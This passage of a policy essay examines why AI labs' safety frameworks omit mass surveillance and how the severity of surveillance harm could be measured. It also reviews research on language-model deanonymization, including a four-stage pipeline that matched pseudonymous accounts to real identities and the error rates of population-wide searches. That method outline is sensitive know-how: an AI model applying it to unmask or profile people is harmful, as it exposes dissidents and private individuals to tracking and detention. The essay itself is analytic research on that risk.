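Meta comes closest to giving a documented reason that would apply to surveillance, though it doesn't name surveillance. Its four criteria are very similar to OpenAI's. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms won't meet the criteria because the harms "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them, and it leaves these harms to other safety processes.

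There is a good practical argument for this policy. Frameworks exist to stop a release before it causes irreversible harm. If harm accumulates slowly, a company has time to notice it, ban the users responsible and improve its safeguards. Asking the same small team to handle every serious social problem could also distract it from preventing a pandemic.

Meta's list makes the argument less convincing. One of the outcomes it wants to prevent is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams", although these scams ruin people one at a time, over weeks or months, and banks can sometimes return the money. Meta's scenario depends on whether AI makes the scams possible for significantly less cost or time, and a surveillance scenario could use the same test.

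The main difference seems to be that financial losses are easy to add up. If 100,000 people each lose $10,000, the total is $1 billion, but there is no agreed way to total the harm to 100,000 people under police surveillance. This is my reading of the list rather than Meta's explanation, but it also fits OpenAI's legal framework, where the examples of severe harm are deaths or property losses from a single incident. Surveillance rarely causes either in one incident.

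Version 3.1 of Google's framework recently introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. These levels so far cover weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and Google says it may add others. It could add one for surveillance without anyone having to show that surveillance is as bad as a pandemic.

### Governments as perpetrators and customers

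Frontier safety frameworks seem to leave surveillance out partly because governments employ the people most able to carry it out on a mass scale, and governments also buy AI. Companies don't give this reason themselves. It is inferred from how they describe attackers and safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks can do a lot to stop such people, but much less to stop an agency that has signed a contract, passed every check and believes it is acting legally.

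Powerful actors do appear elsewhere in the frameworks. Meta considers both state and non-state attackers. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model won't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends the same for company insiders, up to the chief executive. So difficulty restraining powerful actors isn't a sufficient reason to ignore them. But Anthropic's proposed measures are mostly meant to prevent theft, jailbreaks and abuse by insiders, and a government that buys access openly presents a different problem.

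A more cynical version of the argument is that companies avoid a surveillance threshold because they could lose government business over it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 showed that this risk can be real. The department wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

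The department argued that existing law already governed surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The two sides had not agreed by the department's deadline at the end of February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court in March.

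Anthropic accepted the loss of a major customer over the issue, which is evidence against the cynical explanation in its case. It also makes the gap in the company's framework more striking. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February, in the last week of the negotiations, and neither it nor the July version made surveillance a threshold.

Anthropic's contractual exception applied to one customer's use of any model, however weak, whereas a capability threshold would apply to every user, but only once a model became capable enough. Amodei's argument depended partly on what AI can do with records that agencies could already buy. Anthropic could test that claim on its own models, and the result would matter for customers who have never negotiated a contract with it.

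### Whether weaker models can already do it

Frontier frameworks address dangers that arise with the newest models. If older models can already do most surveillance tasks, a threshold would come too late, and safeguards on the next model would only send users to a competitor. This explanation is also an inference, but the evidence for its premise is fairly good. The agent that profiled academics and found 70 claims per person used GPT-4o, and AutoProfiler improved more from a better method than from a better model.

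Companies already reason this way about other risks. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. But the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Under either policy, the availability of other models is a reason to reconsider safeguards, but the company must still assess the danger.

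The older models' results also leave out the harder parts of an analyst's work, such as finding unknown targets in a large population and keeping their profiles up to date. Newer models may be much better at these tasks. Companies need evidence about them whether they assume the threshold has already been crossed or is still far away.

### Usage policies and the law

The best-documented explanation is that companies handle such problems outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic writes that it considers other risks important besides catastrophic ones, and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy (the rules customers agree to when they use a model) and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies both restrict tracking or profiling people without their consent. The companies look for violations and can close accounts, as OpenAI did with the users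 who asked for help with a tool for monitoring protests.

Handling surveillance through usage policies has advantages. Whether surveillance is wrong often depends on who is doing it and why. A model may use exactly the same skills to find a missing child as to find a dissident. A usage policy can allow the first and forbid the second, which a capability threshold can't do because it measures only the skills. A company can also enforce a usage policy today, without first deciding how to measure the harm.

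But a usage policy works only when the company can see what its users are doing and is willing to act. It does little once someone has stolen a model's weights or the developer has released them. The company may also see little of what an agency does on the agency's own secure network. Account bans come after at least some of the misuse has happened. Refusals are unreliable too. ChatGPT helped with 60% of Hussain and Vincent's plain surveillance requests.

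The law has a similar weakness, because much surveillance is legal where it happens. A government that wants to watch its opponents can often pass a law that permits it. Even in countries with strong courts, rules written for human investigators may be based on the assumption that watching everyone is too expensive.

Biological weapons are the strongest counterexample to the argument as a whole. Laws and usage policies already forbid making them, but companies still set thresholds for them because a ban doesn't specify when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. If laws and usage policies are not enough for biological weapons, which almost every government opposes, they are unlikely to be enough for surveillance, because many governments conduct it themselves.

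### How manipulation entered the frameworks

Harmful manipulation shows that a danger doesn't have to be physical to be included in a framework. This means using AI to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, for example by interfering in an election. Like surveillance, manipulation existed long before AI, often serves governments and causes harm that is spread across many people.

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It removed the category in April 2025, even though its recent models had reached the "medium" level for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It added in the framework that many of the problems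 need society-wide solutions.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. It accepted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excuses the developer. The same objection applies to surveillance, because legislators can restrict what the police do with a model, but only the developer can test it before release.

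A year later, OpenAI listed manipulation again, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote the framework partly to comply with the EU Code, which requires companies to cover manipulation. OpenAI hadn't announced that persuasion now met its five criteria, so it probably added manipulation because of the legal requirement. Google goes further and includes a critical capability level for manipulation in its main framework.

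Putting manipulation on the list did not settle how to measure its danger. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it, though it sets them for the other three categories. It also suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If the EU made surveillance a mandatory category, companies could likewise respond with a heading and a promise to monitor. To require more, regulators would need to specify how much harm counts as severe and what a test should measure.

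## Measuring the severity of surveillance without counting deaths

OpenAI treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Surveillance can do great harm without reaching either figure, so a threshold for it needs another way to measure severity. The main candidates are the number of people detained or coerced, the severity criteria in the United Nations' guidance for businesses, economic loss, and the loss of people's ability to organise or dissent.

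### Existing definitions of severe harm

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No |
| California, SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California, but a fall in share values doesn't count | Yes |
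| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | No |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | No number | No number | No |

SB 53 also covers harm only if a frontier model does one of three things in the incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, as well as information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI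 model.

New York's definition is now almost identical, but the earlier version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) set the threshold at 100 deaths. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The governor of New York signed the final amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states halved the number to 50, which suggests that the exact figure is a convention. People who propose a surveillance threshold shouldn't have to justify their number more rigorously than these states did.

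Changing these laws to cover surveillance would be easier in New York. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them. The text published by the New York State Senate lets the state's new AI office recommend any change to the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives SB 53's figures as examples of severe harm rather than as a complete definition, which leaves some room for other harms. Its example mentions only deaths, though the law also counts serious injuries.

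Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deliberately avoids a statutory definition and deals with SB 53 in a separate document. Surveillance could fit this wording if it helped to end democracy in several large countries. But two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a given model made that likely, and the wording wouldn't help them settle it. Anthropic is more specific about new biological weapons, where it has in mind events comparable to or worse than COVID-19. A surveillance threshold could likewise name a historical case for comparison.

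Google's harmful manipulation level is the closest existing precedent for a surveillance threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", likely resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google calls the level exploratory, doesn't list the contexts and gives no number for "severe". But the definition covers effects on people's beliefs and choices, which also account for much of the harm from surveillance.

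Google also recognises that manipulation does its harm slowly, and cites this "lower velocity of harm" as one reason not to demand very costly protection for the model's weights. It still keeps manipulation in its framework, and surveillance could be treated the same way.

### How surveillance escapes these definitions

Surveillance usually enables harm that a person then carries out, such as an arrest or a beating. This shouldn't be enough to exclude it, because a biological weapon also needs a person to release it, and SB 53 covers models that "materially contribute" to a harm. But the law counts expert assistance only when it is for weapons. For ordinary crimes, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight, and the listed crimes don't include kidnapping or false imprisonment. A model that picked out people for unlawful detention, with an officer approving each name, would fall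 outside SB 53's definition however many people the police detained.

The harm is also spread over many people and years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force uses a model to find and imprison ten dissidents a week, and one in ten dies in custody. The force would cause 52 deaths a year, but no single incident would come close to 50. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, but at this rate even 2,000 deaths would take almost 40 years.

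When surveillance works, it may leave no event to count. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies six government and police systems and uses the term "anticipatory repression" for coercion, intimidation and harassment that come before any opposition has formed. If a government shoots 60 protesters, SB 53's numerical thresholds could at least capture the incident. If it arrests the organisers a week earlier instead, nobody dies, and a measure based on deaths would rate its surveillance as less harmful because it was more effective.

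### People detained or coerced

The most direct alternative is to count the people an authority detains, tortures, forcibly moves or coerces with threats after identifying them through surveillance. Adding up the time each person spends in detention gives a total in person-years, which distinguishes a night in a cell from ten years in prison. The count needs a rule about which detentions to include, since police also use surveillance to catch murderers. A reasonable rule would include people detained for their opinions, religion, ethnicity or associations, and people detained without a fair hearing.

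Xu Xu (2021) found evidence that surveillance increases this kind of harm. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, he argues that dictators have trouble telling who opposes them, so they buy general support with public services. Digital surveillance lets them identify and arrest their most determined opponents and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that adopted a system with the change over the same period in places that had not. After adopting a system, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

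The design assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed similar trends without the systems. If officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests might have happened anyway. Records of political arrests in China are also incomplete. The study is still useful for choosing a measure because it connects surveillance to specific acts against people. It also shows that a count of detentions would miss people who were never arrested but were worse off because they lost public services.

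### The UN severity criteria

Under the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of a human rights impact by three criteria. Scale is how grave the impact is for the people affected, scope is how many people it affects or could affect, and irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to their earlier position. According to the UN's interpretive guide, an impact can be severe on one criterion alone. Torturing one person is severe because of its scale, even though its scope is small.

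These criteria suit surveillance better than a count of deaths because they cover lost liberty and privacy directly, and they also apply to harm that doesn't happen all at once. Companies have already used them. In 2018, Facebook, now Meta, published an assessment of its effects in Myanmar that it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. BSR based it on the Guiding Principles and considered how serious each harm was, how many people it affected and whether anyone could remedy it.

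But the Guiding Principles were written to help companies decide which problems to deal with first. Their commentary says that severity in this context is relative to the other impacts a company has identified. A company could therefore rank surveillance as its worst human rights problem without learning whether it was bad enough to delay a release. A capability threshold needs a fixed line, which these criteria don't provide. They are more useful for deciding which harms to count and which to weigh most heavily.

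### Economic loss

Economic loss already appears in most of the numerical definitions, so it would be the easiest measure to add to a framework. The best-known evidence of economic loss from surveillance comes from East Germany. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of roughly 16 million people. The informers often reported on their colleagues, neighbours or friends.

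*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compares parts of East Germany that had different numbers of Stasi informers per resident. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already unusual, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The paper therefore compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border. These counties could have similar economies but different levels of spying, because the Stasi's regional offices differed in how heavily they relied on informers.

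After reunification, people from counties where the Stasi had spied more heavily trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. These effects lasted long after the Stasi closed, which weakens the argument that a new government can undo the harm of surveillance by deleting the files.

The results are harder to apply to AI. The study compares counties with more spying to counties with less, and every county had some, so it can't show the total harm the system did. The spying's effects probably also depended on the use of human informers. Someone who learns that a friend reported on them has a good reason to trust people less, while someone who learns that a model read their messages might lose trust in the government or in phones instead. The Stasi evidence doesn't show whether economic losses from AI surveillance could be smaller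 for this reason, or larger because a model can watch many more people.

A more basic flaw in measuring severity by economic loss is that it gives more weight to richer victims. Imprisoning a banker for a year destroys far more income than imprisoning a farmer, although both lose a year of freedom. Financial limits make more sense for cyberattacks, where the damage is often financial.

### Lost capacity to organise or dissent

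Many people who fear AI surveillance worry mainly about what it would prevent, such as protests, independent unions and opposition parties. This measure of severity would be how much less people can do together because somebody is watching them.

*AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) combined records of almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts with data on thousands of episodes of local unrest. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that those purchases reduced later unrest.

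The second finding was harder to establish, because places that buy facial recognition differ from places that don't. So Beraja's team used the weather, which officials can't control and which affects protest, since people are more likely to protest when it's good. They found that good weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

This is good evidence that surveillance can suppress collective action, but it doesn't translate easily into a severity score. The unrest data came from news reports, which may miss small protests or ones that the authorities censored. Governments that bought facial recognition may have hired more police at the same time. Some unrest is violent, so not every prevented protest is an equal loss. The study also can't show whether people stayed quiet because they were satisfied or because they were afraid, and the surveillance did more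 harm if they were afraid.

Research on chilling effects looks more directly at fear. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they think someone is watching. *Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics and found that views fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. *Under Surveillance* (Elizabeth Stoycheff, 2016) reports an experiment with 255 people, some of whom read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought most others would reject, although the effect depended on whether they considered such surveillance justified.

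Both studies are weak evidence about lost political capacity. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and someone who stops reading about car bombs on Wikipedia may read about them elsewhere. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do after a brief prompt, which may not predict how they behave after years of being watched. Both studies also took place in or around a democracy where few people expected to go to prison for what they read.

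Measuring fear can also mislead because people change their behaviour only if they know or suspect that someone is watching. A secret system could give the police thousands of names without having any chilling effect. Because a government could also frighten people with a system that doesn't work, a threshold for a model's capability shouldn't depend too heavily on how much fear the system causes.

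### One week in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a predictive policing system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. It combines information from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and phones, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a police app connected to the system and found that officials were collecting information on lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding one's neighbours.

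In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked official bulletin about the platform as part of the *China Cables*. The bulletin covers four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. In total, they locked up 16,389 people, or 67% of those flagged. Chinese officials called the leaked documents fabrications, but experts who examined them for the journalists judged them authentic.

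The platform predates today's language models, so the week is a useful test of the measures but not an example of frontier AI misuse. Suppose a frontier model had produced the same list.

Under SB 53, the week would almost certainly not count. The model wouldn't have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and officials, not the model, would have detained people. The exclusion for lawful federal activity wouldn't matter, because it doesn't cover foreign governments.

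Whether the detentions meet the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on what counts as "grave injury". If two years in a camp counts, the detentions from a single week exceed the threshold of thousands of people several times over. If only physical injury counts, it depends on how many detainees the guards injured, which the bulletin doesn't record. In 2022, the UN human rights office found allegations of torture in the camps credible and concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by stating whether prolonged unlawful detention is a grave injury.

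The number of people detained is the clearest measure, at 16,389 in one week. If each person were held for two years, a figure assumed only for illustration, the total would be about 32,800 person-years. The bulletin can't show how many of these people would have remained free without the platform. Officials in parts of Xinjiang reportedly had detention quotas and might have filled them with other people. An assessment of a model would have to subtract the detentions that would have happened anyway.

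The week would count as severe under every one of the UN criteria. Loss of liberty and possible torture are grave harms, thousands of people were affected, and nobody can give them back the lost years. The scope could be much wider than the bulletin's figures, because the platform also collected data about people it never flagged. But the unlawful detention of 50 people might also count as severe, so the criteria give little help in deciding how many detentions a threshold should require.

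Economic loss gives the lowest score. If each detainee lost $5,000 of income a year, again an invented figure, the two-year loss would be about $164 million. Even for a million detainees, a commonly cited estimate for the whole campaign, it would be $10 billion, a small fraction of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. SB 53 wouldn't count lost wages at all, because they aren't damage to property. Adding the cost of broken families and abandoned businesses would raise the total, but economic loss is clearly the wrong measure of severity because it rates mass internment as moderate.

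The bulletin contains almost no information about lost capacity to organise. Researchers would need to know how often people in the region met, worshipped, complained and protested before and after the platform arrived, and how that changed elsewhere over the same period. Such data would take years to collect, if the government allowed it. This measure could therefore guide a threat scenario written in advance, but it would not help much in checking quickly whether a harm had occurred.

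### Comparing lost rights with deaths

A serious objection to this is that violations of rights can't go on the same scale as deaths. A year in a camp isn't a fraction of a death, and people have rights partly so that nobody can trade those rights against other benefits. An official exchange rate between the two would also invite abuse. A company might argue that its model was acceptable because the expected number of political prisoners counted as fewer than 50 deaths.

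One response is to convert detention into equivalent deaths and see how much the result depends on the conversion rate. Health economists compare illnesses by giving each year of ill health a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. Suppose that each death takes away 40 years of life and that a year of detention is as bad as losing one-tenth of a year of life. The 32,800 person-years from the Xinjiang week would then equal about 82 deaths, or about 820 if a year of detention were as bad as losing the whole year. Both totals are above California's threshold and below OpenAI's. Detaining a million people for two years would equal 5,000 deaths even at the lower weight, which would meet OpenAI's definition.

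People who accept different weights within this wide range can still agree on how to classify the case. The exact weight matters only for cases close to the threshold. The exercise doesn't show that the conversion is morally right, and every input except the number of detainees is an assumption.

People who reject the conversion can still accept a surveillance threshold, because a definition can have separate limits joined by "or". SB 53 does this with deaths and property damage. Its figures work out at $20 million per person, while the lowest reading of OpenAI's figures, 2,000 people or $200 billion, works out at $100 million per person. Nobody seems to have intended either ratio as the price of a life. Deaths and property damage are separate signs that something has gone badly wrong, and unlawful detention could be a third, with its own limit.

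This still leaves some comparison between the two. Putting detentions in the same definition as deaths implies that a certain number of detentions justifies the same precautions as a certain number of deaths. But that is a much weaker claim than saying the two are equally bad, and governments already have to make such judgments when they divide a budget between hospitals and courts.

Separate limits also miss the case of a government that watches people so effectively that it rarely needs to arrest anyone. Deaths, detentions and measurable economic losses could all be low while no one dared to start a union or an opposition newspaper, so a definition of severe harm based only on those limits would give the most complete form of control the lowest score. The definition would need a further condition, stated in words as Google's manipulation level is, that names the activities people must remain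 able to carry out. Assessors would have to apply it by judgment, and they would probably disagree more often than they would about a count of prisoners.

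## Error rates when a whole population is searched

The harm a surveillance system does depends partly on how many people it picks out and how many of those are the wrong ones. A method that rarely makes mistakes will still make thousands of them if a government runs it on millions of people. The February 2026 study by Lermen and colleagues, which supplied the Hacker News result, also contains the best evidence so far on how language models perform as a search covers more people.

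### From one profile to 89,000 accounts

The agent in the Hacker News test named 226 of 338 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name nearly all the rest. The researchers had left institutions, locations and the names of colleagues in the profiles. The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly, and 9 of 36 people from a forum about software careers correctly and one wrongly. Many of the careers posts were about general topics, and many different engineers could have written them.

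A single score for an agent can't show what happens when the attacker becomes more cautious or the number of candidates grows. Lermen's team therefore also built a pipeline with four stages:

- **Extract:** a model condenses each person's posts into a short profile.
- **Search:** software turns the profiles into lists of numbers that are close together when the profiles have similar meanings, and retrieves the closest candidates.
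- **Reason:** a model compares the candidates on this shortlist and picks the likeliest.
- **Calibrate:** a model rates how plausible each match is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off yields fewer names but more reliable ones.

In the largest test, the team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each owner's pseudonymous account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the cut-off set so that 99% of its answers were right, the pipeline found 45.1% of the people. An older matching algorithm found 0.1%, and the pipeline's search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

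The 45.1% recall is imprecise. At that cut-off, the pipeline made about 445 correct matches and only about four wrong ones, so one or two more errors could change the result noticeably. Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% for the same number of candidates at the same precision in a separate analysis of pool size.

The 0.1% also makes older methods look weaker than they are. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov designed the algorithm in 2008 to match film ratings that Netflix had released without names, and Lermen's team had to adapt it to 332 attributes such as skills and employers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Netflix ratings with 1,000 candidates. The algorithm found 56% of people when the attacker knew two of their ratings and 98% when the attacker knew eight. GPT-5 did much better only with two ratings, when it found 79%.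 Language models mainly add the ability to work from ordinary writing, which the older algorithm can't process.

People who write more are also easier to match. In another test, Lermen's team split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them using only what the users had said about films. At 90% precision, they rejoined the accounts of 3.1% of the people who had discussed just one film in both accounts, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

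### Test subjects who weren't hiding

Researchers can score a deanonymization method only on people whose identities they already know, so it is hard to test on people who are hiding. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had linked their account to LinkedIn, and people who do that have little reason to keep their employer or home town out of their posts. A reader of an online summary by Lermen and colleagues raised this objection, and the researchers accept that the recall they measured may be higher than it would be for people who want to stay anonymous.

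They argue, however, that the rate of wrong answers should carry over, because a well-calibrated method should give no answer when a profile contains too little information. Data in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) help to check this. Wen and Li had a model write 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then asked 15 AI setups to name the person behind each one. When the models were highly confident, they were right 90% of the time about professors but only 48% of the time about actors.

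The lower precision for actors is weaker evidence against Lermen and colleagues than it looks, because precision and recall together imply about the same rate of wrong answers in both groups, roughly six wrong names per 100 interviews. Precision fell because recall dropped from 51% for professors to 6% for actors, leaving far fewer right answers to set against the wrong ones. The same would probably happen with people who are careful about what they post.

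Wen and Li also tried to identify the people behind all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with names removed. Lermen's team had attempted only 33 of these, choosing scientists who discussed their past research. Wen and Li repeated each promising search up to four times and kept only the names that came up consistently, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Some of the 43 could still be wrong, since they had no list of participants to check against and a model can repeat the same mistake across searches.

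Nobody appears to have repeated the 89,000-candidate test, but newer models do well on a related task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55.5% of the anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. The model had no web access and no list of candidates, according to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026). From a single comment, it also gave the right username for 69% of very active Reddit users, but for only about 2% of people who rarely posted. The lower figure is more relevant to a dissident who has written little in public. None of these figures measures how often the model names somebody when the real author is unknown to it, and that rate is needed to judge a search of a whole population.

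### A formula for precision

Every person in the Hacker News tests had a correct match. In a real search, many people won't have one, perhaps because they have no LinkedIn page or have never posted on the forum. Lermen and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for this.

Suppose an attacker runs a method on $N$ people. A share $\pi$ of them have a match among the candidates, so $\pi N$ people are findable and $(1-\pi)N$ are not. This $\pi$ is the base rate, written $p$ in the earlier formula. Three rates describe how the method behaves:

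- $R$ is recall, the share of findable people whom it matches correctly.
- $M$ is the share of findable people whom it matches to the wrong candidate.
- $F$ is the share of unfindable people for whom it gives any match at all.

The method then gives $\pi N R$ right answers, $\pi N M$ wrong answers about findable people, and $(1-\pi) N F$ wrong answers about everyone else. Dividing the right answers by all the answers cancels $N$:

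$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

The earlier formula is the special case where $M$ is zero, which applies when a method only answers yes or no.

$F$ has no effect on precision when everyone searched for is findable, as in the agent's test. There, $R$ was 67% and $M$ was 7.4%, giving a precision of 90%. $F$ can't be estimated from that test. If it were also 7.4%, a value chosen only for illustration, the agent's precision would be 82% with half the people searched for findable, 47% with one in ten findable, and 8% with one in 100.

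### Larger pools and rarer matches

The three rates can themselves change with the number of candidates, because a larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen's team measured recall on subsets of the 89,000 accounts and then extrapolated the trend to larger pools.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, with reasoning | Recall at 90% precision, search only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
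| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45% | 12% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27% | 0% | Extrapolated |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. The measured results are good evidence that hiding in a crowd of tens of thousands gives little protection. The figure for 100 million is far weaker evidence, because it assumes that the trend continues in a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any the team tested. On Reddit accounts split by date, the team measured recall with up to 10,000 candidates and extrapolated to about 35% at one million, an estimate they call coarse.

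To estimate precision when matches are rarer, the researchers ran a version of the pipeline on 5,000 Reddit users who had a match and 5,000 who didn't, measured the three rates, and used the formula to calculate precision for different values of $\pi$. They report that recall at 90% precision is still about 9% when only one person in 10,000 has a match. They calculated this result and never ran a search in which matches were that rare.

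The formula shows that little data supports the result. With $\pi$ at one in 10,000 and recall at 9%, a precision of 90% requires $F$ to be at most about one in a million. A test on 5,000 people without a match can't measure a rate that low, because a single false match would put $F$ at one in 5,000, which is 200 times too high. The calculation therefore seems to depend on a cut-off at which the pipeline made no false matches.

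Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.06%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of attempts. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5% instead of 90%. The true rate could be even higher if the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 5,000 people. A measured $F$ of zero would also explain why recall levels off at 9%, because making matches rarer would then have no effect on precision. The experiment shows that the pipeline can rank some correct matches above every false one in a test of this size, but not that anyone could reliably find one person in 10,000.

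### Searching 10 million people for 10,000 dissidents

A method that only labels people gives a simpler example. Suppose a government searches the messages of 10 million people for 10,000 dissidents, using a model with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are invented. The model correctly flags 5,000 dissidents, but it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 9,990,000 people. Only 33% of the people it flags are dissidents.

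To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model could make only about 556 false flags, which is a false positive rate of 0.0056%, or one eighteenth of the original. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. The original model would have a precision of 83% if there were 100,000 dissidents, and less than 5% if there were 1,000.

But the government could run a slower, more careful check on the 14,990 people on the first list before acting. If this check kept 90% of the dissidents and wrongly kept 1% of the others, the final list would contain 4,500 dissidents and about 100 other people, for a precision of 98%. The rarity of dissidents is therefore much less of an obstacle to a government that has the resources to check its results.

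The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A model that mistakes a joke for a threat may well do so again. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments where models decided which records belonged to the same person. Once a profile contained one record from the wrong person, the models were more likely to accept another from that person. Qwen3-32B, for example, accepted a wrong person's record 33% of the time when a four-record profile was clean and 65% of the time when it already contained an error. A profile that a model updates for months could become less accurate even as the added records make it look better documented.

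### Why researchers report recall at very low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to explain their objection to average accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. The two attacks have the same average accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people and the second is practically useless.

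They then tested a real membership inference attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. It was 60% accurate on an even mix of records that were and weren't in the data. But among the 1% of records it rated most likely to be in the data, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was zero.

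Researchers prefer the false positive rate to precision as a standard measure because it doesn't depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. Readers can then work out precision for whatever population they have in mind. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, still follows this convention, using recall at low false positive rates as a primary measure of its membership inference attack.

Even so, a false positive rate of 0.1% is too high for searching a country. At that rate, two thirds of the flags in the example above were wrong. Verifying a lower rate also requires testing more people. By the same rule of three, showing that a model's false positive rate is below 0.0056% would require about 54,000 people who weren't targets, and the model would have to flag none of them. Tests on a few hundred people, like the one of the Hacker News agent, are far too small to show this.

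### SKYNET

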